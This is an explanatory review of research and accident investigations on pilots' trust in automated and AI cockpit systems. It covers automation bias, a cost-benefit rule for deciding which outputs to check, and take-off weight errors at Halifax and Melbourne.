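*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) found a closer connection between trust and behaviour. The study compared 14 military pilots with 14 people who had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions in an F-16 simulator while directing four drones. The system combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation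 to attack. After each decision, participants learned from a message whether it had been correct.

Participants' in-flight trust ratings averaged 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions where the system began with good recommendations, and 2.37 in the two where it began with bad ones. Participants also followed more of the recommendations in the missions that began with good ones. Their trust scores on a questionnaire after each mission correlated with the share of recommendations they followed (a correlation of 0.48), but their in-flight ratings did not correlate significantly with that share.

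The two studies are compatible. Scielzo and Lin varied the system's accuracy a great deal and told people about every mistake, so trust and behaviour would be expected to change together. The Army aviators might not have noticed the difference between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy in five-minute trials. If so, behaviour would have varied mainly between individual aviators, and the questionnaires did not predict those differences.

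Pilots in the F-16 study scored higher than the novices on propensity to trust (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). This is more evidence against distrust by default, but the pilots were 17 years older on average, and older participants tended to score higher. Participants could open the individual drones' readings to check the combined score. How often they did so would have been a direct measure of checking, but Scielzo and Lin do not report it.

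### Missed events and wrong advice

Time spent using automation does not show whether people catch its mistakes. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave people an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, along with instruments they could use to check it. They separately counted omission errors (missing events) and commission errors (following wrong instructions), the two forms of automation bias.

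In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates in a simple flight simulation. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that signaled when to respond to the gauges and the map. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

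The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41 per cent, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. The events were therefore easy to notice for someone who was looking for them. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, against 84 for those without it. The aid reduced the total number of errors but introduced a new kind, and whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

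In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six. Like the invented Pilot A, they followed most of the aid's mistakes even though they underrated it. They estimated that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

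Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66). In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer commission errors (−0.44), but she concludes the opposite in the text. The table is more plausible, since people who doubt an aid have a reason to look at the gauges. But the checking may have led to the doubt, since students who checked more often would also have discovered more of the aid's mistakes.

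Mosier and Skitka's team also tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, even after a reminder that five other indicators were available. Experience did not prevent this commission error. A fire warning puts a pilot under far more pressure than most advice does, because waiting could be disastrous if the warning is true. The trials therefore don't show how often pilots would accept a wrong fuel figure during a quiet cruise.

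In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tried to make pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on how they performed. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the results. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

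Mosier and colleagues found that some pilots, when explaining their decisions, wrongly remembered seeing evidence they would have expected to see. A pilot who shuts down an engine may sincerely recall other signs of fire that never appeared. A test team that asks "Did you check?" afterwards can therefore get an honest but false answer, which is a good reason to record what the instruments show and where the pilot looks.

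Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs in these simulations and found no significant difference in their error rates. Overall, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six chances for each. The second student in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other work. The pairs did not use the scripted calls and replies that airline crews use, so the experiment is weak evidence about those procedures.

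Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 among students who were told only that they could verify the aid's instructions. Telling students they must verify the instructions had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a later journal article. To catch an omission, a person has to keep looking even when no instruction has appeared, rather than just check one on the screen.

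### Asiana Flight 214

A missed event of this kind contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013. The Boeing 777 was too high as it neared the runway. According to ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*, the captain unknowingly stopped the autothrottle from controlling the aircraft's speed by choosing an unsuitable autopilot mode and taking other actions. The aircraft sank below the correct path and slowed, and the crew did not notice the falling speed. They began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, too late to avoid the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died and more than 200 were injured, KQED reported.

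The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", as quoted by AOPA, the American association for private pilots and aircraft owners. Besides reliance, the board's list of contributing causes includes the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, and fatigue, according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014). The board also cited non-standard communication between the pilots and inadequate supervision by the instructor monitoring the captain.

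The crew relied on the autothrottle to control airspeed when it was no longer doing so. The board found that the aircraft's systems had behaved as designed, so a pilot could reasonably have rated the autothrottle as fully reliable on a questionnaire, and better information about its reliability would not have solved the problem. To notice the error, the crew needed to compare the airspeed indicator with the speed they wanted, a check that works whatever the pilot believes about the mode.

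An eye tracker in a simulator could show whether crews look at the airspeed in the same situation. The time between the first clear loss of speed and the crew's response would show whether looking had any effect. A single accident cannot show how often crews make this mistake, because nobody investigates the thousands of approaches on which they catch it.

### When pilots refuse or override AI

The best-known case of a pilot refusing AI comes from the ACE programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes how the programme uses dogfights between aircraft to study how people and AI work together. Its aims include measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting trust. Seck's *Teaming Up With AI* (2023) reports that in an early experiment, one pilot kept turning off his AI assistant before it could help him fly, because he was convinced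 it would make mistakes and endanger his mission.

The pilot's behaviour is clear evidence that he distrusted the AI, but showing that he was wrong to would require a record of how the AI performed in the same situations. He was also unlikely to change his mind, because he couldn't see how the AI performed while it was off. A test team can address this by having the AI make recommendations that the pilot can't see while he flies, then comparing them with what he did.

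ACE researchers later tried to detect trust during flight. Air Force test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while sensors in the cockpit recorded their physical responses. According to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, the researchers wanted to know how far a pilot would trust AI to handle a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. The programme also tracked pilots' eye movements and recorded how they used the AI's controls, according to Scielzo and Lin. A pilot who keeps looking up from the battle display to see what the aircraft is doing probably has some doubt about the AI or wants to anticipate the next turn.

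Heart rate and sweating are harder to interpret. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis of trust because they reflect stress more directly than trust, and a hard turn in a jet can raise the heart rate of a pilot who trusts the AI completely. Scielzo and Lin found a small difference in heart rate around when people learned whether they had been right. But they lost much of their data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the sensors' signal, and they describe the link with trust as preliminary.

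In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell combined several measures during live combat manoeuvres. The pilots did combat tasks while a simulated AI flew the aircraft. When the researchers added a system intended to direct the pilots' attention, the pilots performed their tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the AI more. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before. To find out, researchers would need to make the AI fly badly on some runs and see whether the pilots still stepped in.

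### One faulty drone among four

A pilot directing several drones must also decide whether a fault in one should reduce trust in the others. Psychologists call this spread of distrust the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested it with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, and that one drone made errors in four of the scenarios. The pilots had to watch for faults, report odd behaviour and choose a drone to attack a ground target.

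The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but it increased their workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their abilities differed, to see whether this helped pilots tell them apart, but found no significant effect. Lyons stressed that this was a single study with a small sample and that others should repeat it. With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust.

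Whether the pilots were right to keep trusting the other drones depends on why the first one failed. A damaged sensor on one drone gives little reason to doubt the rest, but if all four run the same software and the error lies there, the others may fail too. A stronger test would include both kinds of fault and give pilots enough information to tell them apart. Pilots with well-calibrated trust would keep using the other drones after a sensor fault and become more careful with them after a shared software fault.

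### Trust over the course of a flight

A pilot's trust in the same aircraft may also change from one minute to the next. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a two-seat light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The Canadian company Ribbit flew it for about 200 hours between 2021 and 2023, with a safety pilot either on board or supervising from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed videos and flight data and estimated their trust at each point, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated how much trust they had needed to leave the system in control. The paper's model predicts that a person will take over when their trust falls below that threshold.

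The threshold was low while the aircraft was taxiing. It rose during take-off, when the safety pilot's hand hovered over the disconnect switch, and fell again once the aircraft had climbed high enough to recover from an engine failure. Trust grew slowly during cruise, where the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. The threshold was highest during landing. A hand over the switch therefore reflects both how much is at stake and how good the pilot thinks the system is.

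Takeovers can be a misleading measure of trust. The pilots sometimes took control on the ground because they wanted to go faster and the system accelerated and braked more gently than they liked, though they did not consider it dangerous. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, they accepted larger and quicker movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew it could control the aircraft more precisely.

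The trust curves are weak evidence. The participants rated their trust long after the flights, by watching the recordings for signs such as hand position and disconnections. A curve based on when a pilot took over will seem to explain why the pilot took over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not plan the flights as a study of trust, and most of the team worked for the company that made the system. In a new study, pilots could quickly rate their trust at agreed points in each flight, before they know how it will turn out.

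### Choosing a measure

A test team should choose its measure based on the decision it has to make about the system. For most questions, the team also needs something to compare the result with.

| Question | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Will pilots use the system? | Delegation and time switched on, for each task | Their performance on the task without it |
| Will pilots reject wrong answers? | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
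| Will pilots notice what the system misses? | Events missed while the system is silent | Events missed by pilots working without the system |
| Do pilots look at the evidence before acting? | Eye movements to raw instruments | Their decisions when the instruments disagree with the system |
| Can pilots take over soon enough? | Time from the first visible sign to takeover | The time available before the aircraft is in danger |
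| Why do pilots refuse or override the system? | Interviews and ratings during the flight | A recording of the same moments |

For an AI system that calculates fuel or landing distance, the most important measure is how often pilots accept wrong answers. If one answer in four is wrong, pilots will soon become suspicious and check more than they would on an ordinary flight. Giving each pilot a long run of right answers and only one or two wrong ones is more realistic, but it requires more pilots. To show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots accept fewer than a tenth of wrong answers, the team needs to present 29 wrong answers if pilots accept none of them, or 46 if they accept one. At two wrong answers per pilot, that requires at least 15 or 23 pilots respectively. The team will need somewhat more in practice, because a pilot who misses the first wrong answer is more likely than others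 to miss the second.

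## Deciding which AI outputs a pilot should check

A crew that fully checked every output would have little attention left for flying. Designers and airlines can decide in advance which outputs deserve a check by comparing what it is likely to save with what it costs. A check is worth making when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·r

The left side is the average amount a check saves, and the right side is the average amount it uses. Both need the same unit, such as minutes of a pilot's attention.

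- **p** is the chance that the output is wrong. It should come from tests of the same task in similar conditions, because one pilot sees too few cases.
- **d** is the chance that the check exposes a wrong output. It depends on how crews carry out the check on an ordinary working day. Researchers who observed 60 airline flights for the Flight Safety Foundation's *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010) found that checklists and monitoring work less well than people generally assume, so a value of d taken from the written procedure is probably too high.
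- **L** is the loss the crew avoids by finding the error, less the time needed to put it right.
- **c** is the time the check takes, which the crew spends whether the output is right or wrong.
- **f** is the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance that the check disagrees with a correct output. For example, a pilot's fuel estimate may differ from a correct prediction because the pilot rounded the numbers.
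- **r** is the cost of settling a false alarm, perhaps by repeating the estimate with exact figures. The factor (1 − p) appears because a false alarm can occur only when the output is right.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system predicts how much fuel will remain on arrival, and the crew compares the prediction with its own estimate. The following figures are invented for illustration. One prediction in 200 is wrong (p = 0.005). The check catches 90 per cent of wrong predictions (d = 0.9) and falsely flags 2 per cent of correct ones (f = 0.02). The check takes 2 minutes (c = 2), and resolving a false alarm takes 5 minutes (r = 5).

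A check takes an average of 2 + 0.995 × 0.02 × 5, or about 2.1, minutes. It saves an average of 0.005 × 0.9 × L, or 0.0045L. The check is therefore worth making if L exceeds the equivalent of about 467 minutes of attention. Crews make about 222 checks for each error they catch, and those checks take about 467 minutes in total.

This check is not justified for an error that would lead to half an hour of replanning, but it clearly is for one that could leave the aircraft short of fuel. For losses in between, the airline has to decide how much pilot attention it would give up over a couple of hundred flights to prevent one unplanned landing. It may reasonably set L above the average loss from an accident if it especially wants to avoid rare disasters.

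A quicker check can be worthwhile at a much lower L. Suppose a gross-error check, a quick comparison with a rule of thumb, takes 10 seconds and catches half of the errors. With the other figures unchanged, it is worthwhile once L exceeds about 107 minutes, and the two-minute check is the better choice only above about 917 minutes. The errors that a rule of thumb misses also tend to be small, which strengthens the case for using it routinely and saving the longer check for when something looks odd.

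The result also depends heavily on p, the probability that a prediction is wrong. If one prediction in 20 were wrong, the two-minute check would become worthwhile at about 47 minutes. Crews should therefore check more when conditions differ from those in which the system has a good record.

Earlier research has also weighed the demands on pilots' attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The best strategy for monitoring the automation did not depend on its reliability. However, that model addresses how often to look at a task over time, while the rule above addresses whether to test a single output, a decision that depends heavily on reliability.

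### What a disagreement means

Suppose crews check 10,000 predictions in this example. Fifty are wrong, and the checks expose 45 of them. The other 9,950 are right, but the checks disagree with 199 of those. The crews therefore see 244 disagreements, of which only 45, or about 18 per cent, point to a real AI error. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

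P(AI wrong, given a disagreement) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f) = 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0199) ≈ 0.18

The share is low because wrong predictions are rare. The same effect occurs with collision alarms in cars. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are so uncommon.

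A crew used to false disagreements may learn to side with the AI. This would be a bad habit even though the AI would be right four times out of five, because a disagreement raises the chance that it is wrong from 0.5 to 18 per cent. Spending five minutes to settle the matter is then worthwhile if L exceeds about 27 minutes, assuming the crew reaches the right answer.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four laboratory experiments on how people respond when many alarms are false. The 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm, alongside other work. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. When half or fewer were true and participants could not verify them, most participants left a significant number unanswered, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

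Letting participants compare an alarm with the underlying data greatly reduced the effect, even when the comparison took more effort. However, adding another task changed the result. This supports giving crews a second source to settle disagreements, and testing it when they are busy. The first experiment used students, and airline procedures may make pilots more persistent.

Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the share of alarms that many people responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If a crew followed up only 18 per cent of disagreements and could not tell which ones reflected real errors, it would catch about 17 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 90 per cent. The check would then be worthwhile only if L exceeded roughly 2,500 minutes.

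### When the check uses the same wrong input

If a crew checks an AI system's calculation using the same wrong aircraft weight, they will get the same wrong answer. Accidents have followed takeoffs at speeds calculated from wrong data.

A check that uses the same input as the AI can catch only mistakes in the calculation. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of those, but about nine in ten of the AI's errors start with a wrong input. Then d falls to about 0.1, and the check is worth doing only if L exceeds about 4,200 minutes.

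Agreement from such a check is also poor evidence that the prediction is right. In the original example, agreement lowers the chance that the prediction is wrong from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,950. With d at 0.1, the chance falls only to about 1 in 218. The crew has spent two minutes and may feel reassured, but has learned almost nothing. Disagreements become less informative too. If f stays the same, the AI is actually wrong in about 2.5 per cent of them.

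Designers can raise d by tracing each of the AI's inputs back to its source and choosing a check that uses different sources. The fuel burnt since take-off meets this condition only if the AI did not use the same figure. A check that shares some inputs with the AI can still be useful, but the airline should count only the errors that the check could expose.

### Making answers cheaper to verify

Developers often add explanations to help people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. A description of how the system reached the answer is usually not enough to verify it.

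They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI system says only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that the maze has a solution, but a faulty path does not prove that it has none.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the system has to pick the nearest. Seeing the shortest paths to all three exits would let a person confirm the choice, but seeing only a path to the recommended exit would not. Similarly, if a system shows the fuel remaining at only one diversion airport, the crew can check whether the aircraft can get there, but not whether another airport would be better. It therefore makes sense for the pilots' associations to demand several options, as long as the list includes the best alternatives.

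To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies in which people made decisions with AI explanations. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did no better than whichever of them performed best alone. In three others, the pair did do better, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The five clear successes all had explanations that let people verify the AI's answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, so hindsight may have influenced the sorting.

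Verification is also worth less when the person has no good alternative to the AI's answer. In another of their examples, an AI system is right only 10 per cent of the time, but two people can tell perfectly when it is right. Its help raises one person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent and the other's from 50 to 55 per cent. So for a pilot, L is small if rejecting a wrong answer leaves the crew guessing.

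In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 online workers had to find the true exit from a maze with four possible exits. They were not pilots, and little was at stake. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

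Highlighting the suggested path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, but not on small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than a suggestion with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the rule's terms, the highlighted path lowered c and the larger bonus raised L.

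In another version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample was so small that as many as 18 per cent of similar workers might still accept one. More importantly, software that can detect where its path crosses a wall can reject that path without a person's help. Designers should have the system make every check it can make reliably, and leave the pilot the checks that need information the system doesn't have.

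The simulated AI's explanations were also unrealistically good, because the explanation for a wrong suggestion always contained a visible mistake. A language-model assistant may give a plausible reason for a false answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more quickly when shown either source passages or an explanation written by a language model, but those shown the explanations were worse at detecting the AI's errors. This suggests that, for questions about an aircraft system, it is better to show pilots the relevant lines of the manual than a paragraph justifying the answer.

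Confidence figures may cause a similar problem. In experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. They did not rely too much on the AI when they saw only search results and extracts from sources, but they did when its verdicts and confidence scores were added. The pilots' associations want a confidence level with each option, so developers should test whether the figure makes pilots check doubtful answers more carefully or accept more of the confident ones.

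### Sorting cockpit outputs

When time is short, checking can do more harm than good, even if the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a collision is as bad as losing a million minutes, and checking an evasive manoeuvre delays it enough to raise the chance of a collision by one percentage point. With the earlier values of p and d, the check prevents an average loss of 4,500 minutes, but the delay adds an average loss of 10,000. So c has to include both the pilot's time and any danger the delay creates.

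*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, says that lawyers can examine an output before relying on it but airline pilots cannot. Pilots cannot check an evasive manoeuvre in advance, but they can check a fuel prediction for a landing three hours away. The paper also suggests that lawyers can split a task and use AI only for the parts they can verify. A crew choosing a diversion airport could likewise let the system collect the options, then check the runway and weather themselves.

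More time does not guarantee better checking. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people followed AI advice less blindly when they had enough time after receiving it. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), also about emergency medicine, cites a study in which people given more time were more likely to drop their own decision and accept the AI's. An airline should therefore specify what the crew compares during that time.

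The table applies the rule to four kinds of output. Its entries are judgments about typical cases, not measurements, and an airline would need to replace them with figures for its own aircraft and systems.

| Output | Time available | Severity if wrong | Independent source | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel prediction | Minutes to hours in cruise | From an extra landing to running out of fuel | Usually, such as fuel loaded minus fuel burnt | Compare at set points in the flight, and more closely when reserves are low |
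| Diversion airport | Usually several minutes, less in a fire | From delay to an unsafe landing | Partly: controllers, charts and the crew's own fuel estimate | Look first for facts that would rule the airport out, such as a closed runway |
| Fault diagnosis | Seconds to many minutes, depending on the fault | Severe if the crew shuts down a healthy engine | Sometimes: other instruments that do not use the same sensor | Confirm before any step that is hard to reverse |
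| Evasive manoeuvre | Seconds | Collision | Rarely one the pilot can use in time | Test the system before flight and do not delay the manoeuvre to check it |

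## Checking a calculated answer in flight

Pilots have five main ways to check a number from a computer. This section starts with the method that can expose the smallest error before the crew acts and ends with the one that gives its result only afterwards.

A separate calculation by the second pilot is the strongest check. Each pilot takes the inputs from the original documents, enters them on a separate device and gets an answer before seeing the other's. Even a one-knot difference then means that something is wrong. If each pilot made an unnoticed slip once in 1,000 calculations, and the slips were independent, both would slip on the same calculation about once in a million, and even then they would seldom reach the same wrong answer. The method misses errors that both calculations share, such as a wrong weight on the load sheet or a fault in software that runs on both devices. It also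 loses much of its value if the second pilot only reads over the first pilot's entries, because people tend to see the number they expect.

An airliner's flight management computer often holds its own version of a figure the crew has calculated on a tablet. Comparing the two exposes a mistake made in only one of them, but somebody has to make the comparison. At Auckland in March 2003, the crew of a Boeing 747 wrote the take-off weight on a card as 247,400 kg instead of 347,400 kg, and looked up speeds for the lower weight. The flight management computer had the right weight and had calculated its own speeds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the captain replaced these with the speeds for the lower weight. The speeds differed by about 20 knots, but the software gave no warning, and the aircraft's tail struck the runway.

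Pilots can use raw instrument readings to detect that a computer is working from a wrong height, speed, fuel quantity or temperature, unless the computer got the figure from the same sensor. The readings can't confirm a forecast, and no gauge shows the right speed for take-off.

A gross-error check, which compares the calculated answer with a rule-of-thumb estimate, catches a wrong leading digit or a wrong unit but misses smaller errors. It also fails if the pilot bases the estimate on the same wrong input.

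Finally, the crew can note what the computer predicts and compare it with what then happens. This can reveal an error from any source, including one nobody had thought of. But the crew has already acted on the answer by then, so the method helps only if there is still time to change the plan.

### A descent and a fuel balance

An airliner at 35,000 feet has to be at 3,000 feet by a point near the airport, and the flight management computer shows where to start down. Pilots can check the computer's answer with a rule of thumb that allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet. Descending 32,000 feet therefore takes 32 × 3 = 96 miles. Many pilots add about a mile for every 10 knots the aircraft has to slow down, so slowing from 290 to 210 knots adds 8 miles and brings the total to 104.

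If the computer shows 110 miles, wind could account for the difference. In an 18-minute descent, an average tailwind of 50 knots carries the aircraft 15 miles further. If the computer shows 74 miles, only a headwind of about 100 knots would explain the gap, so the crew should check the entries. Someone may have typed 13,000 feet instead of 3,000, which takes 30 miles off the answer. A pilot who started down at 74 miles would arrive about 10,000 feet too high. An error of 1,000 feet in the same entry would change the answer by only 3 miles, which is too little for the rule of thumb to detect.

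The rule also works during the descent. With 50 miles to go, 8 of them for slowing, the aircraft should be 42 ÷ 3 = 14 thousand feet above its target altitude. If the target is 3,000 feet, the aircraft should be at 17,000 feet. If the altimeter shows 20,000 feet, the aircraft is too high, but the crew still has time to extend the speedbrakes or ask the controller for a longer route.

A pilot can check the remaining fuel with one subtraction. For example, an aircraft leaves with 12,000 kg, and the meters in its fuel lines show that the engines have burned 7,400 kg. That should leave 4,600 kg, but the tank gauges show 4,100 kg, so 500 kg is unexplained. If the aircraft burns 2,400 kg an hour, that is enough fuel for about 12 minutes of flight.

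The 500 kg gap may mean that the departure figure was too high, a gauge or meter is wrong, or a tank is leaking. Repeating the subtraction half an hour later helps to separate these causes. If the gap is still 500 kg, the departure figure was probably wrong, while growth to 800 kg suggests a leak or a worsening instrument fault. The subtraction would miss a leak between the meter and the engine, because the meter counts that fuel as burned. To catch such a leak, the crew has to compare the 7,400 kg with the flight plan's prediction for this point.

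The crew should plan on having 4,100 kg until it finds the cause. A computer that starts from 4,600 kg will predict 500 kg too much on landing, even if the rest of its calculation is correct.

Crews also check the departure fuel figure by converting the litres on the fuel receipt into kilograms and comparing the result with the gauges. A cockpit recording from Melbourne in 2009 shows a captain and the ground engineers doing this in 38 seconds, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau.

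### The take-off calculation

Airline crews have the most practice at checking a computer's calculations before take-off. They need three speeds, a flap setting and a thrust setting, all of which depend on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. V1 is the decision speed, after which it is too late to stop on the runway. VR is the rotation speed, at which the pilot raises the nose. V2 is the speed for a safe climb if an engine fails.

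Airlines seldom take off at full thrust when the runway is long enough to use less, because lower thrust makes engines last longer. Crews usually reduce thrust by entering an assumed temperature higher than the real one. Engines produce less thrust in hot air, so a higher assumed temperature gives a lower thrust setting.

The crew does the calculation on a tablet or laptop called an electronic flight bag, which has replaced paper manuals and performance tables. One pilot enters the weight, wind, temperature, runway condition and other data. The application returns the speeds and settings, and a pilot types them into the flight management computer. With the paper tables, pilots worked through the steps themselves. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau says the computer turned this into simple data entry, which pilots can do almost automatically, with little conscious oversight.

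Regulators therefore expect three of the checks described above. *AMC5 SPA.EFB.100(b)(3) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), states that each pilot should calculate independently. The crew should then make a formal cross-check, using both calculations and the same data from other sources on the aircraft. They must also make a gross-error check before accepting the results. The *EFB approval checklist* (2026) from North Macedonia's CAA has inspectors look for the same three procedures, a plan in case the application fails, and training that stresses "fully independent calculations".

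Some airlines used to require less checking. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2017) describes one operator's procedures, introduced in 2003 with the CAA's acceptance. The two pilots cross-checked each other at several stages but used a single flight bag. The aircraft's manufacturer later recommended that the pilots calculate separately.

Operators also have to show that the application itself is accurate. EASA's bulletin *Conduct of Accuracy Tests for Type B Electronic Flight Bag Application* (2024) gives voluntary recommendations for testing performance and weight calculations. Such tests are necessary, but they would not have prevented any of the three events below, because the software's answers were consistent with the data that the crew or the software itself had entered.

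| Take-off | Figure used | Correct figure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax, 2004 | 239,783 kg (probably) | About 353,800 kg | Rotation at about 130 knots instead of 162, with far too little thrust |
| Melbourne, 2009 | 262.9 tonnes | 362.9 tonnes | Rotation at 145 knots instead of 161, with too little thrust |
| Belfast, 2017 | −52 °C | 16 °C | Engines at 60 per cent of their maximum rated thrust |

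### Halifax: the previous flight's weight

On 14 October 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter of MK Airlines ran off the end of the runway at Halifax, Canada, hit an earth bank and crashed, killing all seven people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A04H0004* concludes that the crew had probably used speeds and thrust calculated for the aircraft's weight on its previous take-off, from Bradley airport in Connecticut. Fire had destroyed the cockpit voice recording, so the investigators compared the likely mistakes with the flight data. Only the Bradley weight gave both the recorded rotation speed and the recorded thrust.

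MK Airlines' laptop software had one page for take-off performance and another for weight and balance. When a user returned to the performance page from the weight page, the software replaced the weight there with the weight page's figure, without notice. The weight page probably still held the figure from Bradley. The airline had explained this automatic replacement in its short instructions for loadmasters but not on the page for pilots. The replacement also removed a warning that the correct weight would have triggered, since it exceeded the 321,580 kg maximum for the reduced engine rating the crew had probably selected.

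The captain should then have re-entered the weight and repeated the calculation. The Board thinks this most likely wasn't done, because two pilots were very unlikely to make the same error. That reasoning is slightly weaker than it seems, since both would have used the same laptop and a second pilot who opened the weight page would have faced the same trap.

The airline also required a gross-error check against a printed table. For 350 tonnes, the table gave a rotation speed of 160 knots and a V2 of 172. The laptop's figures for the Bradley weight were 129 and 137, so the check would have exposed the error. The Board concluded that the pilots had not done the check. Fatigue had probably made shortcuts more likely, because the first officer had left his hotel in Luxembourg more than 21 hours earlier.

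Later checks could do little to catch the error. The pilots copied the speeds by hand onto a card that probably showed the correct weight, so comparing the card with the load sheet would not have revealed the mistake. The software could print a card that included the weight used to calculate the speeds, but the airline had chosen to keep its own card.

A gross-error check does not always catch a mistake. In 2002, another MK Airlines crew at Sapporo, Japan, calculated their take-off speeds using a weight of 258,000 kg instead of 358,000 kg. They used the same wrong weight for the gross-error check, so the speeds agreed. The crew noticed the slow acceleration and abandoned the take-off at 30 to 40 knots.

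The AAIB's *Boeing 737-33A, G-ZAPZ* (2013) describes a similar software trap. A captain forgot to enter the aircraft's weight, so the electronic flight bag used the weight from the previous flight. The crew did not cross-check the data, and the aircraft had a tailstrike at Chambéry, France.

### Melbourne: one wrong digit

On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The first officer meant to enter a weight of 362.9 tonnes, which included a tonne for late changes, but typed 262.9. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau thinks he probably hit the 2 instead of the 3 next to it. The error got past five checks in the airline's procedures that could have caught it.

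The captain first looked over the entries on the flight bag. He had about half a minute, while the first officer was radioing the controller and other people were talking in and around the cockpit. He later said he had become distracted. The two pilots should then have read aloud and compared the weights in the flight bag and the flight management system, but they did not. A further comparison of the two weights was meant to be silent, so the investigators could not tell whether it took place.

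The pilots compared the speeds in the flight management system with those on the flight plan. But the first officer had copied the flight plan speeds from the flight bag, so the comparison could reveal only copying errors.

The fourth chance to catch the error came when the first officer read out both weights. He read 361.9 tonnes correctly from the flight management system. The flight plan showed 262.9, but he said "326.9" and then corrected himself to 362.9. Thinking he had miscopied the number, he changed the handwritten 2 to a 3. The paperwork now agreed, but the speeds were still wrong.

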